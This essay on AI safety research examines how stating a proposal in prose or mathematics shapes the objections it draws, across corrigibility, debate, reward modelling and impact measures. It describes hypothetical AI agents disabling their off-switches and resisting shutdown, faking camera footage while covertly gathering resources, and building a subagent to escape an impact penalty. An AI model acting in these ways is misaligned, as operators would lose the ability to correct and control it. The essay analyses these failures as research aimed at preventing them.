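# How the Form of an AI Safety Proposal Affects the Counterexamples It Draws

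## Proposals, counterexamples and the forms a proposal can take

AI safety researchers look for ways to build AI systems that do what people intend, and that people can stop or correct when they do not. Much of their work consists of proposals, which describe methods for making a system safe. A proposal may be a paragraph of ordinary English, a set of instructions, a formula or a theorem. Other researchers then search for counterexamples, which are situations where someone follows the proposal and the result is unsafe or useless.

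The form of a proposal seems to affect the counterexamples it draws. When a proposal is a formula, critics can work out what it implies in an unusual case and report that an agent would score well there while doing harm. Critics of a proposal in prose more often complain that they cannot tell what it requires. Researchers may abandon sound ideas too early if mathematics makes them look worse than they are, or build on unsound ideas if prose makes them look better. Four kinds of proposal have a long enough record of criticism to examine: corrigibility, impact measures, debate and reward modelling.

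### What the four kinds of proposal try to achieve

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its operators without resisting or manipulating them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argued in *Corrigibility* (2015) that capable agents will lack it by default. An agent with almost any goal achieves more of that goal if it keeps running and keeps the goal, so it has a reason to stop its programmers from switching it off or rewriting it, even when it knows that they made a mistake. Soares and colleagues wanted a design in which the agent never has that reason, since a clever agent might get round any barrier that only restrained it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger is well established. He points out that an agent may have several goals, including some that a catastrophe would frustrate,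 and that the most thorough experiment on current models used a task with no serious harm at stake.

An impact measure is a penalty on how much an agent's actions change the world, or change what anyone can achieve in it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can penalize breaking the vase, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list every possible disruption. A penalty on change in general would cover the disruptions the designer didn't list. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, hoped that this would make many otherwise unsafe goals safe even for a very powerful system, provided the designer could still get useful work out of it. Overman and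 Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, later adapted an impact measure called attainable utility preservation to agents built on language models.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides between them. The aim is to let people supervise systems whose work they could not check alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates this with a choice of holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only the point where the exchange stops, not every argument about holidays. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Recent tests of this claim have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments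 Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Human judges benefited, while the effect on weaker AI judges ranged from clear improvement to a loss of accuracy.

With reward modelling, designers do not have to write down the goal. People judge examples of behaviour, a model learns from those judgments to score behaviour, and an agent is then trained to score well. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) named two assumptions behind the technique: that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. They cautioned that they were offering a research direction, not a plan that would achieve alignment once carried out. Developers still adopted the technique widely. According to *Preference learning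 in shades of gray* (2026), reward models remain central to the later stages of training language models, and the best-known ways of making them more robust still leave blind spots that a system can exploit.

### From prose to theorem

A prose statement gives a proposal in ordinary language, which the reader must interpret before applying it to a case. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from a 1942 story, are an early example. Leike and colleagues note that the same story exposes flaws in the laws, so a prose statement can still draw counterexamples.

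A list of requirements is still prose, but critics can dispute it line by line. Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, not prevent the pressing, not cause it, ensure that any successor it builds obeys the same button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. Thorstad starts from a shorter list by the philosopher Elliott Thornley and removes the ban on causing the button to be pressed, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. That disagreement could have gone unnoticed if the proposal had been a paragraph praising "accepting correction".

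A procedure specifies what to run. Debate has five steps: both agents see a question, both state an answer, they take turns making statements, the judge picks a winner, and each agent aims to maximise its chance of winning. Some of these steps are more precise than others. The turn-taking is exact, while the judge might work from an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

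A formula defines its terms mathematically, so a reader can derive what it implies in a given case. Amodei and colleagues considered a simple impact measure, the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the world's present state and its initial state. They immediately saw that an agent penalized for this distance would resist every source of change, including the weather and other people.

A theorem adds assumptions and a conclusion that follows from them. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge with limited computing power settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists believe this class is far larger than the one such a judge could check alone. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

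One paper can contain most of these forms, so form is a property of a statement rather than of a whole paper. *Corrigibility*, for example, has a prose definition, the five requirements, a formula that combines the agent's normal goal with a goal of shutting down, and theorems about that formula. Mathematical notation also doesn't guarantee precision. The formula in *Corrigibility* depends on already having a function that rewards safe shutdown, which Soares and colleagues concede in a footnote is unrealistic because defining safe shutdown is a hard problem in its own right.

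### Four objections to one household rule

Suppose a household robot must fetch a cup from the back of a crowded shelf. Its owner gives it a rule in prose, "do not make a mess." An engineer replaces this rule with a formula that requires the robot to choose, among the plans that deliver the cup, the one with the smallest *N*, where *N* is the number of objects it moves. The robot can lift three jars out of the way, take the cup and put the jars back, which gives *N* = 4. Or it can pull the cup straight out and knock over an open tin of paint, which gives *N* = 2.

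The formula requires the second plan, which leaves the floor covered in paint. This is an **exploit**, a counterexample in which an agent satisfies the letter of the proposal but defeats its purpose. Anyone can confirm this one by counting. Similarly, the cleaning robot that Amodei and colleagues use as their running example might hide messes under something opaque or switch off its own vision if it earns reward for an environment free of messes.

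A critic can also object to the formula without mentioning the paint or any robot. Tidying a room moves many objects without making a mess, and a table can be scorched without moving at all. This is a **mismatch objection**, which shows that the formula does not capture the concept it is meant to express. An exploit also shows how an agent would end up in a case where the formula and the concept differ. Amodei and colleagues raised both against a penalty on "empowerment", a measure of how much information an agent's choices carry about the future state of its surroundings. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses counts as at most one bit of empowerment, which is a mismatch. An agent trying to lower its empowerment might destroy a vase to lose the option of breaking it later, which is an exploit.

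Next the engineer proves a theorem. If the robot recognises every object and predicts every collision correctly, it will never move more objects than the job requires. The proof is sound, but the robot's cameras can't see behind the jars, so it can't recognise every object. Someone who makes a **premise objection** like this accepts the theorem but argues that one of its assumptions is false or unsupported. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raised a premise objection to reassuring theorems about systems that learn their goals from people. Those theorems relied on strong assumptions about the system's rationality, and Carey described systems that ignored a shutdown command because their model of the reward was faulty.

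The owner's prose rule is open to a **vagueness objection**, which is that the rule is too unclear to predict what the robot would do. For example, if the owner asks for bread, it is unclear whether flour on the worktop counts as a mess. Without knowing what the robot would do, a critic can't show that it would do something wrong.

Prose rules and formulas can both draw counterexamples and charges of vagueness. The prose rule also has a counterexample, since a robot that never cooks makes no mess but is useless. The formula can also be called vague, because somebody has to decide whether a tin and the paint inside it are one object or two.

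### What would count as an answer

Mathematical form may draw edge-case exploits that a prose version of the same idea escapes. If so, exploits should cluster on the formal versions and disappear when someone rewrites the formula more carefully. This hypothesis would be weaker if critics had described the same exploits when the idea existed only in words, or if the exploits came back after every rewriting. Yudkowsky (2016) offered a rival explanation in *Edge instantiation*, conjecturing that for most goals people might "formalize or teach", the highest-scoring outcome lies at an extreme that looks bizarre to them. On that view, the problem comes from maximising, and a goal learned from examples would suffer from it as much as one written as an equation.

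Does prose hide real flaws? Evidence that it does would be a flaw that was in the idea from the start, that readers of the prose missed, and that someone found by making the idea exact. If readers usually found such flaws first and the mathematics only restated them, the answer would be no. The two questions are independent, and the answer to both could be yes.

The word "escape" covers two different situations. In the first, the prose rule doesn't have the flaw. The paint plan exploits the engineer's count, but it breaks the prose rule, because nobody who asks a robot not to make a mess would accept paint on the floor. In the second, the bread case, the prose has the flaw but nobody can show it. "Do not make a mess" doesn't specify how much mess the robot may make for a given amount of useful work. Whatever case a critic brings up, the owner can reply "I meant within reason", and the critic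 has nothing to refute. An engineer who writes a formula must put a number on that trade, and critics can then look for a case in which the number gives the wrong answer.

The two cases look alike from outside, because critics of the prose stop objecting in both. A related worry comes up in the debate over whether AI systems could take over safety research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith is most hopeful about work that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods, and treats conceptual work as harder to evaluate. If that is right, a lack of objections to a prose proposal is weak evidence that the proposal is sound.

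### The repair test

One way to tell whether a flaw lies in a proposal's idea or only in its formulation is to fix the formulation and see whether the flaw returns.

The engineer could replace the count of objects with the area of surface that the robot leaves dirty. Spilling the paint would now dirty several square metres, so the robot moves the jars. But on its next errand, it must either drip water across a tiled floor or spill ink on a passport, and it spills the ink because that covers less area. The engineer could weight each surface by its importance to the owner, but then the robot needs an account of what the owner cares about, which counting objects was supposed to make unnecessary. After two repairs, the engineer has reason to doubt that a physical tally can stand in for a judgment about harm.

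Safety researchers have long reasoned this way. The wiki entry *patch resistant* uses the term for problems where most simple fixes recreate the difficulty somewhere else, though such problems may still have a solution. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post, explains that when a designer forbids one behaviour, the system often moves to the closest behaviour still allowed, which may be just as dangerous. Soares and colleagues used this argument against adding penalties for deception to an agent's goal. An agent that still gains by misleading its programmers will look for ways to do so that fall outside the definition of "deception". They compared the penalties to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns the bread.

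Repairs to proposals written in prose can fail in the same way. Armstrong and Levinstein describe how an ordinary goal needs more and more safety clauses as the system grows more powerful, such as clauses against imprisoning people or reducing their happiness or sense of liberty.

For this test to work, critics have to describe the flaw before the repair is made. Otherwise they can present any new difficulty as the old one returning. Amodei and colleagues considered repairing the distance penalty by comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had stood still. An agent with this penalty no longer has a reason to resist changes it didn't cause, such as changes in the weather. But standing still is a poor standard of harmlessness for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box. This new flaw comes from the choice of baseline, so it doesn't show that the repair failed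 to fix the original one.

Failed repairs also don't prove that no repair exists. In debate, Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that a debater can produce a dishonest argument which an equally capable opponent cannot efficiently refute. Other researchers then found rules that avoid the problem for a limited class of questions, and later for a broader one, so a critic who had applied the repair test in 2021 would have blamed the idea of debate too soon. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for each individual question in the broader class, where earlier work had one only on average. The class still leaves out questions whose answer depends on small errors in the supporting claims. The paper also proves that no rules can do substantially better while treating human judgment as a black box, which debaters can consult but not look inside.

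### Why the record cannot settle causation alone

Even a complete record of objections and repairs would not show that a proposal's form caused the differences in them, because authors choose the form and formalise what they can. Soares and colleagues studied a shutdown button because it gave them a small model. They said they were nowhere near formalising an agent that understands it might be flawed, which is closer to what they wanted. The formal version of corrigibility therefore covers less than the prose version, and critics may object to it differently for that reason alone.

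A paper full of theorems also probably attracts readers trained in checking proofs and constructing counterexamples, while an essay reaches a wider and less specialised audience. The prose version of an idea often comes first, so critics of the later formula have had more time to think about the idea. A neat exploit also makes a better paper than a complaint that some paragraph is unclear, so published work may overrepresent exploits relative to complaints of vagueness.

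An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would write one idea in both forms, give the versions at random to similar readers, and count the sound objections each version drew. Experiments in other fields have tested precise and loose wording, but none used AI safety proposals. Within AI safety, the closest substitute is a case where the same authors expressed one idea in both words and symbols, and the same critics responded to both.

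## What researchers have said for and against stating proposals mathematically

Researchers disagree about how much mathematics helps a safety proposal. Supporters of formal work believe it exposes confusion and stops authors from explaining flaws away. Sceptics reply that a formula is only as good as the informal argument connecting it to what people care about. Others write in prose but try to make each proposal and each objection steadily more exact.

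### Solving a problem with unlimited computing power

Some theorists first look for a program that would solve the problem on an impossibly large computer, an approach they call unbounded analysis. Extra computing power can only help, so anyone who can't solve a problem with unlimited power can't solve it on a real machine either, and probably doesn't understand what solving it would involve.

Chess is their central example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the last, but no chess move follows necessarily from the position before it. Poe was right that a person was hiding inside the Turk, but his general argument was wrong. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess by examining every legal move,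 every reply and so on to the end of the game. The search is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. No computer could finish it, and 47 years passed before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Still, Shannon had made clear what kind of work a chess program has to do. But he could draw on the theory of computation that Church and Turing had developed since Poe's time, so the example doesn't show that formal statement alone produced the insight.

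Notation gives no such benefit if a symbol stands for something undefined. A paper might define the best chess move as the one with the highest γ, where γ is the ideal goodness of a move. A programmer could write code to display the board and read the opponent's moves, but not to calculate γ. A longer formula can have the same gap in a single term. A designer who can't say how an agent should value damage to its own hardware might add a term ρ for "the value of all such effects". The formula would look complete, but nobody could compute it. The reward for safe shutdown in *Corrigibility* is a term of this kind.

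A formal version can also leave out the difficult part. Some theorists wanted to know how an agent could build a successor that keeps the agent's goals. The problem is trivial if the agent can simulate the successor exactly, because it can just check what the successor will do. But the agent must then be larger than its successor, which rules out the case the theorists cared about, where an agent builds something at least as capable as itself. Practitioners of unbounded analysis treat a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign, and when they find an omission like this one, they add the missing part as a new requirement.

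Their best evidence from AI safety is AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter specified completely. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations and gives a program of length *ℓ* bits a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), so simpler explanations count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward across those programs. Critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of the channel that delivers its reward. Someone who had proposed a vaguer design could have replied that they meant something else, but Hutter could not, because his equation defined the agent exactly. Supporters of unbounded analysis regard AIXI as the first case in which anyone could point out misalignment with complete precision.

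AIXI is evidence that an equation can make a flaw easier to demonstrate, but not that the equation created the flaw. People can state the same worry in words, as Amodei and colleagues did with the cleaning robot that switches off its own vision. The demonstration also applies to an idealised agent, which has unlimited computing power and interacts with the world only through its inputs and outputs. Nobody has an equally complete specification for an agent that is physically part of the world and could damage itself, for example by dropping an anvil on its own head. A defender of a real system can therefore still argue that AIXI's flaw doesn't apply to that system.

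### Alternating between an algorithm and a story of its failure

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original paper on debate, has developed many of his proposals in prose but emphasizes concreteness. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes alternating between thinking of an algorithm that might produce a safe system and thinking of a plausible story in which that algorithm produces a system that deceives its operators and resists correction. One such story is enough to reject the algorithm. Christiano accepts this severe standard partly because inventing one failure is often easier than predicting how an algorithm will behave in practice.

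One cycle starts with an AI system that observes the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will record after a given action. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to predict the ratings, and the system searches for plans whose videos would rate highly. In the failure story, the prediction model eventually captures more about the world than the raters understand. Some plans would then give the system influence in ways that the model represents but no human would notice. The system can use that influence to tamper with the cameras so that they show fake scenes, which can look better than any real future. The search therefore selects a plan that covertly gathers resources and fakes the footage.

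Christiano then adds detail to see whether the story still makes sense. Perhaps the system changes some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, and sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. He finds nothing in the story that contradicts what he knows about the world, so he looks for a better algorithm. His next candidate gives the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they missed, an idea also used in debate. He tells a failure story about that algorithm too.

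Adding detail can also show that a counterexample doesn't work. Christiano considered imitative generalization, a method that searches for a model of the world that people can understand. He imagined it failing with a system that predicts everything by simulating atoms and never learns how the atoms relate to anything people care about. That story was impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. He then changed the story, in effect applying the repair test to his own objection. In the new version, the system reasons in concepts that are simpler than atoms but alien to people, and the difficulty returns.

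Christiano reports that failure stories become easier to tell as an algorithm becomes more concrete. When he can't think of one, he adds detail until he finds one or the algorithm is precise enough to implement. The added detail might reveal an existing flaw, or it might be a poor choice that another author would have avoided. To distinguish these cases, he also tries to tell stories that defeat a whole class of algorithms, such as every version of imitative generalization. If an algorithm survives, he expects the evidence for its safety to be convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to break it, rather than a literal proof.

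### How much discretion the method needs

One commenter on the post compared the method to a technique from programming research for proving statements of the form ∃*x* ∀*y* *P*(*x*, *y*). Here the statement is that some proposal *x* is safe in every plausible world *y*. The technique keeps a list of counterexamples and looks for an *x* that works for all of them. It then searches for a new *y* where this *x* fails, adds it to the list and repeats. A computer can check *P* when it is a property of a program, but in Christiano's version a person has to judge which worlds are plausible and which outcomes are safe.

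Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, approved of the method but asked how to tell when a failure story is compelling enough to abandon an algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until proven otherwise. Shah then offered a story that seemed to fit any algorithm, so counting it as plausible would mean rejecting them all. In this story, developers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works in every circumstance they did consider, and the rule fails when the overlooked one arises.

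Christiano wanted the story to also explain what about the rule and the circumstance leads the model to kill people. He agreed that deciding how much explanation is enough takes discretion, because nobody can specify a model's billion parameters one at a time. So he adds detail a limited number of times and then accepts that the story is plausible enough. Shah concluded that he couldn't yet reproduce Christiano's intuitions and so couldn't apply the method himself, though he said he wasn't judging how good the method was.

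Their exchange suggests that vagueness weakens counterexamples as well as proposals. The household robot's paint spill is beyond dispute, but experts can disagree about whether a story about a future AI system refutes anything. Christiano accepts part of this in *My research methodology*, acknowledging that a theorist can write out every point and line of a network on which an algorithm runs slowly, while nobody can write out every detail of a story about the world. He considers this mostly a difference of degree, and notes that cryptographers also used informal stories about how someone might learn a secret before they had precise definitions.

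Recent work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is more mathematical. Its "matching sampling principle" claims that for any network architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic method of estimation does at least as well, on average, as sampling. Researchers there have an algorithm that uses a network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs to within an error ε, more efficiently than running the network on random samples would. Others can test that algorithm directly, but the general principle is harder to test because a critic first has to decide which methods count as "mechanistic".

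### Whether formalising helps when the concepts stay informal

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, thinks people accept informal arguments too easily. He cites the history of philosophy and of cryptography as evidence that a proposal can look convincing and still contain a hidden flaw. But he doubts that formal statements help much, because formalising an argument is very difficult, and whoever succeeds still needs an informal argument that the formal concepts match the ones people started with.

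Christiano replied that recognising good work is easier than producing it. He applied this to cryptosystems and attacks on them, and also to formal definitions and arguments that a definition is inadequate. If he is right, critics can attack the informal link that worries Dai, and readers can tell whether the attack succeeds. Christiano also thought that many failures in cryptography came from fairly obvious gaps, which people would have fixed if doing so had taken little effort.

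Dai answered with the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Cryptographers spent a long time learning which attacks a cipher must resist, and he guessed that using that knowledge to design AES took perhaps a tenth as much effort. They still have no proof that AES is secure, so in his view they don't know how to recognise a good cipher. He added that cryptography is easier than alignment and that philosophy may be the better comparison.

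The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because it conflates confirming an attack with confirming that a design is secure. A reader can confirm an attack by following one argument, but confirming security means ruling out every attack, including those nobody has thought of. Christiano's claim is convincing about single counterexamples, while the AES example is about judging that a design has no flaws. Dai had already asked how anyone would know when to stop looking for flaws and switch the system on. Mathematics clearly helps a reader confirm a counterexample, but it supports a verdict of safety only if the theorem covers everything that matters, and someone has to argue for that in prose.

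### Conservative rules and work that others can check

A formula may not need to match a concept exactly if it errs only toward caution. David Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture relies on this idea. People would agree on a formal property *Q*, and AI systems would have to show that a plan satisfies *Q* before anyone carried it out. *Q* would be conservative, so that any plan satisfying it avoids some of the worst outcomes and secures a minimum of good ones, such as everyone keeping at least their previous standard of living, but it would not describe everything people value.

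Supporters of stating proposals mathematically argue that informal judgments vary between people, and that one person may judge the same case differently when its description changes. They also cite law, where societies seem to have reduced harm partly by defining more and more exactly what counts as definitely bad.

This partly answers Dai. If the engineer forbids the household robot to touch anything near an open container, the rule blocks the paint spill without defining "mess". It also blocks many harmless plans, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. However, someone still has to show that *Q* secures the minimum, and "standard of living" is no easier to define than "mess". Supporters expect that people could check even a long definition. They note that Google's code runs to several billion lines and that at least three people have reviewed each line. This is good evidence that people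 can check large formal texts, but weaker evidence that they could check this definition, because programmers can run their code and see what it does before anything serious depends on it.

Carlsmith prefers to give AI systems checkable work for a different reason, which is that people have evaluated some kinds of research better than others. In some research, people try to improve a number, such as a language model's error in predicting text. Ordinary science usually has no single number, but scientists can run experiments or use formal methods, and they have often reached agreement. In what he calls conceptual research, people think and argue but never see the answer, and their disagreements persist. He doesn't insist on machine-checked proofs, since people have a decent record of judging ordinary mathematics.

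Carlsmith's categories don't match the division between mathematics and prose. He lists the founding paper on debate as conceptual, alongside early papers on reward modelling and iterated amplification, even though the debate paper contains theorems. He also counts formalising the concepts used in alignment as conceptual work. Both choices fit Dai's point, since others can check what follows from a formula but can judge the choice of formula only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith adds that some conceptual work becomes testable later, as oversight methods did once there were models capable enough to try them on.

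### Paying for objections to a prose proposal

In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his preferred approach, iterated amplification, was doomed. He had described the approach mostly in prose. The post announcing the contest, *Prize for probable problems*, also contains many of the entries. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving them to copies of an AI assistant. Training then produces a faster model that imitates the whole team. This model becomes the new assistant, and the cycle repeats. Christiano hoped that each round would make the assistant more capable while keeping it corrigible.

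Christiano warned entrants that nobody had articulated the ideas clearly, so even if they were completely wrong, it might be hard to explain why. A proponent of the ideas thus acknowledged that prose can hide a flaw. He most wanted critics to raise a problem, consider the natural fixes and show that they fail, which is close to the repair test. When a commenter asked whether to formalise the problem and prove that it has no solution, Christiano said that a proof alone probably wouldn't convince him, because there was too much freedom in choosing the formal version. The earlier criticisms that had changed his mind used no heavy mathematics.

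The largest award, $5,000, went to Dai for an argument in prose. Dai argued that much of what people know about being helpful is like a translator's knowledge of a language, which the translator can use but can't spell out. Christiano's scheme would show a person only small pieces of a task to protect them from manipulation, and the person couldn't apply that kind of knowledge to such small pieces. The system could try to learn helpfulness from people outside the scheme, but Dai thought the same dilemma would return, because large pieces might corrupt those people and small ones would not carry enough information.

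Dai later wrote that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. Christiano said his earlier post had been unclear. He called the objection reasonable but not decisive against his current thinking, and admitted he still had no simple definition of corrigibility. So a reader of the prose had found a serious problem, but neither he nor Christiano could say exactly how much it weakened the proposal.

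Eric Langlois won $3,000 for a more technical objection to meta-execution, a version of the scheme in which each person or model in the team sees very little information, so that no harmful message can reach any of them whole. Langlois argued that meta-execution is probably Turing complete, which means that it could run any program if given a suitable input. Systems often acquire this property by accident, and attackers can exploit it. For example, they can take over a computer by stringing together fragments of code already on it. An attacker might likewise write an input that makes the whole team run the attacker's program, even though no single member sees anything suspicious. William Saunders added that limiting what each member sees could make such inputs harder to detect, and separately won $2,000 for clearly explaining a constraint on the design. Langlois had a definite target because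 meta-execution specifies how the parts pass information to one another.

Elsewhere, critics found the proposal vague. Stuart Armstrong objected that "preserve alignment" was not a valid concept. Another commenter wanted a precise statement of which problems the scheme was supposed to solve. Christiano answered with the rule of thumb that a problem is out of scope if it would also arise with a trustworthy human in the AI system's place. One entrant helped specify the scheme by listing eight favourable assumptions, then argued that it would still fail. Christiano chose the winners by his own judgment, so the awards show which objections he found useful, not necessarily which were sound.

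One critic supplied the mathematics that the proposal lacked. He assumed that each new assistant passes questions it can't handle down to the previous one, and that assistant number *i* wrongly trusts its own answer with probability *pᵢ*. The chance that a long chain makes no such mistake is the product of the terms (1 − *pᵢ*), which stays above zero only if the sum of log(1 − *pᵢ*) converges. With a constant error rate of 1%, a chain of 100 assistants would avoid any mistake only about 37% of the time. Christiano replied that the formula described a different design, because the scheme mainly breaks questions into simpler parts and doesn't hand them to weaker assistants. But he accepted the underlying worry that each round brings new kinds of questions and the designer needs a guarantee about questions that nobody can yet sample.

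## How a formula lets critics derive an exploit: impact measures

Alex Turner, the AI safety researcher who invented attainable utility preservation (AUP), published an equation for it, so critics could object to it without first filling in parts of the design, as critics of iterated amplification had to do. Between 2018 and 2020, they used successive versions of the equation to work out how an agent could incur almost no penalty and still release a second, powerful machine into the world.

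### The AUP formula

AUP rewards an agent for its task and subtracts a penalty for changing what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner explained that the designer starts with a partial goal, such as crossing the room, that doesn't cover breaking things.

Different goals often depend on the same things, and the penalty relies on this. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the example of a robot in a factory. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with every product it could have made. Such damage probably also interferes with the goal the designers had in mind, even if they failed to write it down. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals should therefore still be able to pursue the right one after the designers correct their mistake.

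In state *s*, an agent that takes action *a* receives

AUP reward(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*R* is the reward for the task, and ∅ is doing nothing. The designer also supplies auxiliary goals, numbered *i*. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Rewards are discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. Scale(*s*) is the sum of the values *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), and dividing by it stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The weight λ sets how cautious the agent is.

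The auxiliary goals serve only to measure the agent's abilities, and the agent never acts on them. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to make an agent avoid side effects in their tests. The weight λ had to be chosen more carefully, because reaching the goal ended the episode in those tests, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero and made the penalty equal to the scale. The net reward for a task worth 1 was then 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished it.

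The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalized for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from escaping when its operators are about to switch it off, because escaping lets it keep abilities it would otherwise lose.

### Two baselines

An impact penalty measures how far the actual state of the world is from a baseline state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed that the choice of baseline and the choice of distance measure cause different kinds of bad behaviour.

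Their own measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state of the world:

(1/|*S*|) Σₓ max(Reach(*s*′, *x*) − Reach(*s*, *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the actual state, *s*′ is the baseline, and *x* ranges over the set *S* of all states. A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent could still get back to the baseline, so the penalty for breaking one vase is the same as for breaking a hundred. AUP replaces the states with goals and counts gains in the agent's ability to achieve them as well as losses.

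The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it gives the agent a reason to resist changes that other people cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant where an agent using this baseline takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry customer can't eat it.

The repair that Amodei and colleagues considered is the **inaction baseline**, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. With this baseline, the agent leaves the sushi alone. But suppose it earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so the agent is penalized for as long as the real vase is intact. After collecting its reward, it therefore puts the vase back on the belt.

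The **stepwise inaction baseline** is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, with all its earlier actions unchanged. Under this baseline, the agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by breaking it afterwards. The AUP formula uses this baseline, since *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) starts from the current state. An agent that does nothing therefore receives no penalty, whatever it did earlier.

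Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of squares, then changed one part of its design at a time. The full version passed all five tests.

| Version | Tests it failed | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state baseline | Interference, correction | Stopped a moving pallet; disabled its off-switch |
| Inaction baseline | Offsetting | Rescued the vase, then put it back on the belt |
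| Penalty on losses only | Correction | Disabled its off-switch |
| No look-ahead to delayed effects | Correction | Disabled its off-switch |
| Relative reachability | Correction, offsetting | Disabled its off-switch; put the vase back |

The designers had found several exploits themselves and could trace each to a particular choice in the formula. Each exploit disappeared when they changed that choice, so by the repair test the fault would lie in the formulation and not the idea.

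### Armstrong's second robot

Stuart Armstrong, who had written *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* with Levinstein, found an exploit that was harder to remove. His fullest account is a February 2020 post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. In his gridworld, the task gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button. The only auxiliary goal would give a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button, which stands for some power the designers don't want the agent to gain.

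The agent starts 8 squares from the red button. If it pursued the auxiliary goal, it would walk straight there, so its auxiliary value is γ raised to the power of the distance. With γ = 0.9, that value is 0.9⁸, or 0.430. One step towards the button raises it to 0.9⁷, or 0.478. Armstrong compares the values of the two states directly and leaves out the scale, so the penalty for this step is about 0.048 times the penalty's weight. A second step adds another 0.053 times the weight. A step away from the starting square in the other direction also incurs a penalty, because it lowers the value to 0.387. So far the penalty works as intended.

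But the agent can also reach the parts of a second robot, which Armstrong calls a subagent. The agent assembles the subagent's body without moving, so the shortest way to the red button is still an 8-square walk and the auxiliary value is still 0.430. Before attaching the legs, the agent installs a program with two instructions. If the agent heads for the red button, the subagent must help or hinder it just enough to keep the agent's prospects the same as before. Otherwise, the subagent may do anything to get to the blue button. When the red button is very close, a simpler program works, in which the subagent waits two turns before acting freely.

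Switching the subagent on also incurs no penalty. The formula calculates the auxiliary value as if the agent will pursue the red button from now on, and in that case the subagent would keep the value at 0.430. In fact the agent does nothing for the rest of time, so under the stepwise baseline the actual world and the comparison world are identical, and the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does.

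An earlier post, *Appendix*, shows how much power the subagent could gain. In its example, any robot that reaches a glowing square can teleport from then on, and teleporting is the only way to reach the red button. The penalty makes the agent zigzag down a corridor to stay two moves from the nearest glowing square. A subagent can walk onto one and teleport to the blue button. Armstrong explained in the comments that the subagent could even have the same formula as its maker, penalty included. The penalty would still refer to the maker's abilities, so it would barely restrict the subagent.

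Armstrong also gave a general argument for any set of auxiliary goals. It assumes that the agent can build the subagent in a single action, and that the subagent can see which goal the agent is pursuing and dismantle itself if the agent turns to an auxiliary one. Armstrong thought the argument was most open to criticism on the practical question of whether an agent could build the subagent piece by piece without incurring a penalty. He had no proof that it always could, but he gave examples and expected that a very intelligent agent would usually find a way.

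### What the inaction baseline still prevents

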